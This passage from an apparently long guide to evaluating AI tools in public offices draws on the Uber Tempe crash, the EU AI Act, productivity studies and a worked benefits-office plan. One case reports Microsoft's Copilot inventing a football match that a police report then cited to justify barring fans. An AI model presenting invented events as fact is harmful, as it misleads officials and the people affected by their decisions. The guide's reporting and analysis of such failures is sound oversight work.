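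The same investigation also identified design decisions made long before that evening. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

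About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Measured by the number of cars on the road, that probably looked like progress, but the system failed to drive safely. Uber had given Vasquez an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It had cameras to check on operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

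The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Polk found no basis for charging the company. Other prosecutors charged Vasquez alone, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Public investigators, the family and defence lawyers did the work of contesting what had happened, which took more than five years.

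Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked. But Uber had assigned her to watch a system that seldom fails, a task people do badly, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. A court can find an individual guilty without deciding whether the employer designed the job sensibly.

### A football match that never took place

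The fourth case is still under investigation. In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. A police report used to justify the ban cited a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

West Midlands Police's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to Steerpike in The Spectator. He corrected this in a letter in January 2026. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the match. Guildford said he had believed what others had told him and had not meant to mislead anyone.

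Copilot failed outright, and there is no published target by which it succeeded. The error also got past people who were supposed to assess intelligence. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports the police inspectorate's preliminary view, which suggests that a more accurate chatbot would not have solved the whole problem. If officers were looking for reasons to support a ban, they would have been less likely to question an error that supported one.

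The supporters missed the match, and MPs and inspectors did much of the checking after the decision had taken effect. The mistake was first attributed to one unnamed person, but attention later turned to more senior people. The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, then the chief constable, though she could not dismiss him, according to West Midlands News. By August, when Guildford had left the post, the police complaints watchdog was investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a member of staff (IOPC, 2026). It had not published any findings against them.

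Guildford's first account also shows why an evaluator should ask how a witness knows something. A senior person may repeat in good faith what a colleague told them, and five people who rely on that same colleague count as one source. The search history or saved chat on the original computer is better evidence than any of them.

### What European law now assigns

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, tries to assign some responsibility before harm occurs, whereas courts and inquiries work it out afterwards. Its duties on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

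Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell workers before it uses such a system in the workplace, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

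The Act originally applied these duties to benefits, hiring and similar uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. An office should check the amended text of the Act before relying on these dates.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so systems supplied earlier generally stay under the old rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which is similar to what Rivers did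 with the missing fare.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Herzberg's family could have used a law like this, but Moffatt could not. The family from the benefits office could not use it to recover its missing payments either, although it might have a claim under national law.

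The AI Act also has gaps. Judging by the published facts, its oversight duties would not have applied directly to any of the four cases, even if all of them had happened in the EU. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt. Customers would have had to be told that Air Canada's chatbot was a machine, but the oversight duties probably would not have applied to it. Cars come mainly under separate safety laws, and an officer's use of a general assistant to look up football matches is unlikely to count as high-risk.

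The benefits office's system would be much harder to exclude, because it drafts decisions on whether a claimant qualifies and for how much. The supplier might argue that the system only prepares a decision for a caseworker, since the Act exempts some preparatory tasks. That argument would be weak in an office where caseworkers approve drafts without opening the file.

### What the rules leave to frontline staff

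Neither law specifies how long a caseworker should have to check a draft. The benefits office could send all five caseworkers on a course, give them written authority to reject any letter, and still allow three minutes for a check that takes twelve. "Necessary support" ought to include enough time, but regulators and courts will have to decide whether it does.

Training can make the caseworker's position worse. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor, partly because Vasquez had completed Uber's training. A caseworker certified in overseeing AI will find it harder to say they didn't know the risks, even if they never had time to act on what they learned. Neither law prevents an employer from disciplining someone who approved a bad draft. Whether the employer can do so depends on employment law, the contract and perhaps a union.

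The six-month period for which logs must be kept is also short compared with these disputes. Moffatt's dispute took fifteen months, and Robodebt went back years. A caseworker accused of approving a draft too quickly may need the log to prove that forty other letters were waiting. The office should keep logs for at least as long as a claimant can appeal or sue, subject to the rules on personal data, and let the caseworker see them.

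The Robodebt recommendations go further in some respects. They call for real consultation with frontline staff when the government designs new programmes, and for managers to review and respond to what staff report. Under them, officials should also either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they didn't. In 2018, lawyers had advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department responsible for social security policy had left that advice unfinished.

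### How far cases can be trusted

Cases like these are unusual, because most people who lose a few hundred dollars do not spend fifteen months trying to get it back. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people, but it took two individual challenges in the Federal Court to make the government act. A lower tribunal had already rejected averaging in individual cases, but the department corrected those cases and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other recipients could not easily find them.

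Near misses are even less likely to reach a court. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber kept a record only when a check found a violation, so nobody can work out from its records, or from the one conviction, how common violations were.

Each institution also has a limited task. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty, and a small-claims tribunal decides who owes what. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future accidents and says it does not assign blame. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial tested the competing accounts of the phones. An evaluator who reads only the judgment in a case may therefore miss most of what the organisation did.

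Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and that record could easily have reassured a manager in February 2018. The 2014 advice on Robodebt said only that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But this doesn't excuse everyone. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, yet its software made no allowance for them. In the five years after the 2014 advice, Robodebt officials received several more warnings about averaging.

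One way to limit the effect is to give a colleague the file as it stood on a particular day, without saying what happened next, and ask what they would have done. At the benefits office, the file should include the other complaints the manager received that week, most of which probably came to nothing. If the colleague also overlooks the email about misread wages, the office has less reason to blame the manager and more reason to change how it handles such emails.

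## Weighing the findings and deciding what to change

By now the benefits office has results from a random trial, comprehension tests, interviews and a ten-file skills test, as well as a map of who is responsible for what. Some of these findings will conflict. The evaluator has to work out why, decide how much of the trouble the system causes, and recommend something the manager can do.

### When the methods disagree

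A trial of welfare advice in Newcastle upon Tyne is a useful model. A welfare rights officer visited people over 60 and helped them claim money they were entitled to. Moffatt, White and colleagues randomly assigned 126 people to get this advice at once or six months later (*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, 2006). Questionnaires on health, anxiety and social support showed almost no difference between the groups. But in 25 interviews, people who had gained money said they could pay bills, buy better food and worry less.

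The researchers checked whether the two methods had covered the same people, period and outcome. The interviewees were slightly older and more often ill, but their starting health scores were much like everyone else's. The period was a bigger problem, because by the first follow-up 14% of those owed money had received none, and the others had been getting it for only two months on average. The outcomes also differed. Interviewees didn't expect money to cure their long-standing illnesses, but they had gained independence and peace of mind, which the questionnaires barely covered.

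A team that believes in its project could use these questions to explain away any disappointing result. In a later trial, *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, the interviews were again more positive than the measured outcomes, and the researchers worked through the same checks. The interviews may have been more positive because patients were grateful to the people who helped them, so an evaluator should question favourable results as hard as unfavourable ones.

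Reports of time saved raise the same difficulty. In a survey, technical staff at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, said that AI coding agents saved them a median of ten hours a week. Yet Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that when an engineer used twice as much AI as usual in a week, they recorded only about 10% more code changes. The survey was anonymous and only 16% of employees answered, so nobody can match its respondents to the engineers whose code changes were counted. The outcomes also differ, because 89% of the survey's evaluations mentioned uses other than coding, such as research and planning. In 59%, respondents said the week's work included experiments and learning that had brought no tangible value yet. The estimate of ten hours may therefore be honest even if some of that time was saved on work the company didn't need.

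An average can also hide large differences between people. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that AI cut users' working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But about half saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20%. People can be satisfied with a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, though about 60% said it saved them less than an hour.

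If studies match on people, period and outcome but their results still conflict, the evaluator should give more weight to the better-designed study. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, but it had no comparison group, so randomised trials are better evidence of how much a scribe helps. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty, with a range from a large saving to a moderate loss. Scribes probably save a little time, but they may save none. Averaging this finding with doctors' impressions would make it less reliable.

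Interviews can also suggest a greater loss of skill than test scores do. The radiation specialists said their intuition was rusting while their plans stayed acceptable. Both could be true because they were still making those plans with the AI's help. If caseworkers say their skills have declined but still get nine files out of ten right, the evaluator should check whether the test timed them and included difficult claims. If it did, and they were as fast as before, they have probably lost confidence more than ability. Lost confidence still matters because an unsure caseworker is less likely to reject a wrong draft.

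### Separating the system from what came with it

Organisations often introduce AI alongside higher quotas, fewer staff or hurried training. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of code changes the company accepted. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many changes as before the announcement.

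Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output after adoption with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated the gain, because early adopters were already far more productive before they had AI. The researchers could not isolate the effect of the quota, because it reached everyone on the same day.

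An office that introduces drafts, a new target and a staffing cut on the same Monday will have the same problem. A comparison site helps if it had one of the changes but not the others. Suppose a large office introduces drafts in January and loses a fifth of its caseworkers in April. A neighbouring office loses a fifth of its caseworkers in April too, but has no drafts. Both record the share of letters that come back:

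| | December | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with drafts | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| Office without drafts | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Returns in the first office rose by five percentage points. The drafts account for about one point, which appeared before the staffing cut. The cut accounts for about three, the same rise as in the office next door. The remaining point may be chance, or short-staffed caseworkers may have checked the drafts less carefully.

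The sites need to be alike in other ways. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that the best predictor of how much people used Microsoft's Copilot was their employer, possibly because firms differ in training and management. Two offices of one agency are therefore a better comparison than two agencies. To test whether poor training is to blame, the agency could retrain half the caseworkers first and see whether they catch more errors than the others.

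Gong and colleagues had good reason to trust their comparison of branches that lowered the AI query target at different times. The branches had similar staff and AI use beforehand, and followed similar trends until they lowered the target. But they had individual sales figures from only eight branches, and couldn't tell whether sales rose because staff spent less time on pointless queries, used the assistant better or avoided a rush at the end of the month.

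Where there is no comparison site, the order of events can rule out some causes. A problem that began before the system arrived needs another explanation. Caseworkers might also say they stopped opening claim files "when Maria left". If their logged time on files fell that week, and not when the drafts arrived, the vacancy is the more likely cause.

### Records that look like evidence

However much data the manager's office already has, it may not be suitable for comparing systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating records kept for regulators or routine monitoring as if they were designed for that purpose. Its example is California's reports on self-driving cars, in which companies listed how often a test car left autonomous mode. A company that tested on harder roads could report more of these events without having a worse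 car.

The benefits office could easily make similar mistakes. A signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the letter, and ten complaints are a much higher rate after 200 letters than after 2,000. The supplier's accuracy figure may come from simpler benefit claims than the office handles. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the conclusion an evaluation has to support and then working out what evidence it needs. They offer this as a principle and have not tested it.

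Usage counts are weaker still. At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that in weeks when engineers recorded similar numbers of code changes, heavy users consumed between 39 and 240 times as much AI as light users. The company had set no usage target, so the gap can't be explained by engineers inflating their usage to meet one. Meta has since told engineers that it won't judge their impact by such counts, and Amazon has shut down a usage leaderboard.

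A contract can also prevent an office from collecting better evidence. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe an AI company's draft licence that would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. The benefits office should look for such a clause before it renews its lease.

### When hidden work becomes a target

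Staff can also game a measure of hidden labour. Caseworkers will skim files if the manager rewards short checks, and leave them open over lunch if the manager rewards long ones. A target for fewer returned letters gives the telephone team a reason not to log them.

Staff may also hide savings. Thomas and Uminsky quote an old description of Soviet factories, where "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%", since a better result would raise next year's target. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) said that their organisations soon expected the faster pace, while nobody counted the work of making AI output usable.

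Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several measures with people's own accounts, because several measures are harder to game than one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria instead. This is sensible, but each extra measure gives somebody more to record. To limit that work, the office could run its time study for only four weeks a year.

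Surveillance is harder to avoid. *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that records meant to make AI accountable can also expose employees to monitoring, and that people in low-paid or insecure work are particularly at risk. The log that shows a caseworker had three minutes for a check could also let a manager rank caseworkers by speed. At JetBrains, one researcher replaced the names in the raw records with codes before sharing them, and the team published only combined results.

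Replacing names with codes offers little protection in an office of five. An outside evaluator should keep the individual time sheets, give the manager only office totals, and delete the sheets once the analysis is finished. The office still needs the system's log in case of a dispute, but it can require a stated reason for opening one person's entries and tell that person when someone opens them.

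### What is known about the remedies

The best evidence is for limits on case volume, and it comes from laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer. A machine picks out the parts of each slide most likely to be abnormal, and a specialist called a cytotechnologist examines them. Elsheikh (2012) notes that the machines' most striking benefit was higher productivity, and that US regulators doubled the daily limit from 100 slides to 200 for people who used them.

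Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* that accuracy fell significantly when screeners read more than 100 machine-assisted slides a day. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* reports that cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 lowered the share of slides in which screeners found something abnormal from 10.4% to 8.3%, while the false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Elsheikh explains in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that in most missed cases the abnormal cells were visible in the areas the screener had looked at. The evidence is narrow because the two studies described in the magazine followed only three screeners each.

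Regulators now count the checking of a machine's selections as work. Under the method set out by the FDA (2016), the US medical regulator, examining only those selections counts as half a slide, or 2.4 minutes. A full examination counts as one slide, and doing both counts as one and a half. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed cutting the maximum from 100 slides to 80 per eight hours and counting only the hours people spend examining slides:

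*slides allowed = hours spent examining × 80 ÷ 8*

Someone who spends two hours of the day on other duties could therefore examine 60 slides. An office could similarly limit how many AI-drafted letters each person checks, although checking letters is a different task from examining slides, and there seems to be no trial of such a limit in office work.

Paid time for checking has only indirect support. The slide studies suggest that hurried people miss more. At the software company, where output grew faster than the capacity to check it, He and colleagues found that the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of code changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and much of the remaining review became approval without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, so they did not show that quality suffered. No one has tested whether office workers with more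 time would catch more AI errors or just skim more slowly. Paid time for coordination is also untested, although Duke's full-time post for Sepsis Watch is an example.

Regular unassisted practice could plausibly preserve skill at work, but this has not been tested. The case for a named owner with power to stop the system rests on reasoning about responsibility and on the trial in which a named safety lead helped some teams of AI agents. That trial involved no human staff.

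One example suggests that giving people a way to report burdens can help. At the Chinese medical-device company, branches told headquarters that the target of 200 queries a month took too much time. Headquarters lowered the target without looking at the query logs, which later showed that many of the queries had been pointless. But these employees had a channel to the chief executive's office, and a similar route for claimants is untested.

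Many people advocate worker participation, but few studies have measured its effects. The radiation specialists who helped design a panel showing their colleagues' decisions said it made them more careful, but nobody tested whether it did. One small office can't settle such questions, but a testing hub such as FRAME could, for instance by giving hundreds of people the same drafts to check and allowing some of them three minutes per draft and others six.

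### The finding for the benefits office

Suppose the random trial shows that drafts save 15 minutes each on 150 simple renewals a week but add nine minutes each on the other 50 letters, which involve lodgers, irregular wages or disputed tenancies. The net result is the 30 hours of writing time saved. The evaluator also planted 20 errors in drafts, and caseworkers caught five. The page for the manager could then read as follows.

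| Question | What we found | How sure we are | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do drafts save staff time? | Yes, 20 hours a week after three-minute checks, all from simple renewals | Fairly sure: random trial of 800 letters | Nobody on renewals; caseworkers on difficult claims |
| Do more letters come back? | 32 of 400 with drafts, 24 of 400 without; about 2.7 extra hours a week | Unsure: anywhere from 2 hours saved to 7 lost | Telephone team, and claimants in unpaid time |
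| Do claimants understand correct letters? | 15 of 48 could not name the next step | Sure there is a problem, unsure that drafts cause it | Claimants |
| Do caseworkers catch errors? | 5 of 20; about six wrong letters a week go out | Fairly sure that they miss most | Claimants |
| Are caseworkers losing skill? | Draft users lost one more file in ten than the others | Very unsure: five people | Claimants, if nobody spots a wrong rule |
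| Can anyone stop a faulty rule? | The supplier can see it; only the manager can switch the system off | Sure: contract and six interviews | Caseworkers, who take the blame |

The office will restrict the system to simple renewals and change how it checks them. Caseworkers will compare each draft with the file, look up the rule and redo the sum, which takes about six minutes per renewal. They will also share two and a half paid hours a week to go through returned letters with the telephone team.

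*time saved on writing: 150 × 15 minutes = 37.5 hours*

*checking: 150 × 6 minutes = 15 hours*

*coordination: 2.5 hours*

*net saving: 37.5 − 15 − 2.5 = 20 hours a week*

The office will save as much time as it does now, but someone will check every draft. If fewer hours are available for checking, the number of drafts will fall by ten for each hour lost. Caseworkers will write the other 50 letters themselves, about ten each a week, which will also give them practice with the difficult rules.

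The supervisor will become the system's named owner, with authority to switch it off and restore a payment the same day. The supplier must tell the supervisor about any change to the rules before it takes effect. Each letter will give a direct telephone number and ask recipients to report anything that was unclear or took time to put right. Caseworkers and two claimants will help rewrite the paragraph on what to do next, and the evaluator will test the old and new versions on readers who have seen neither.

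Keeping the system unchanged would leave most errors uncaught. Withdrawing it would add 20 hours of work a week without any clear gain in accuracy. The supervisor checked 100 letters written with the system's drafts and 100 written without them against their files. Three of the first group and four of the second were wrong, which is too few errors to tell whether the groups differ in accuracy.

The plan could still fail. Some renewals look simple only because nobody has reported a change, such as an adult son moving back in. Caseworkers may also use the six minutes for something else. After three months the evaluator will plant another 20 errors, this time only in renewals. If caseworkers miss more than half of them, the office will stop using the drafts.
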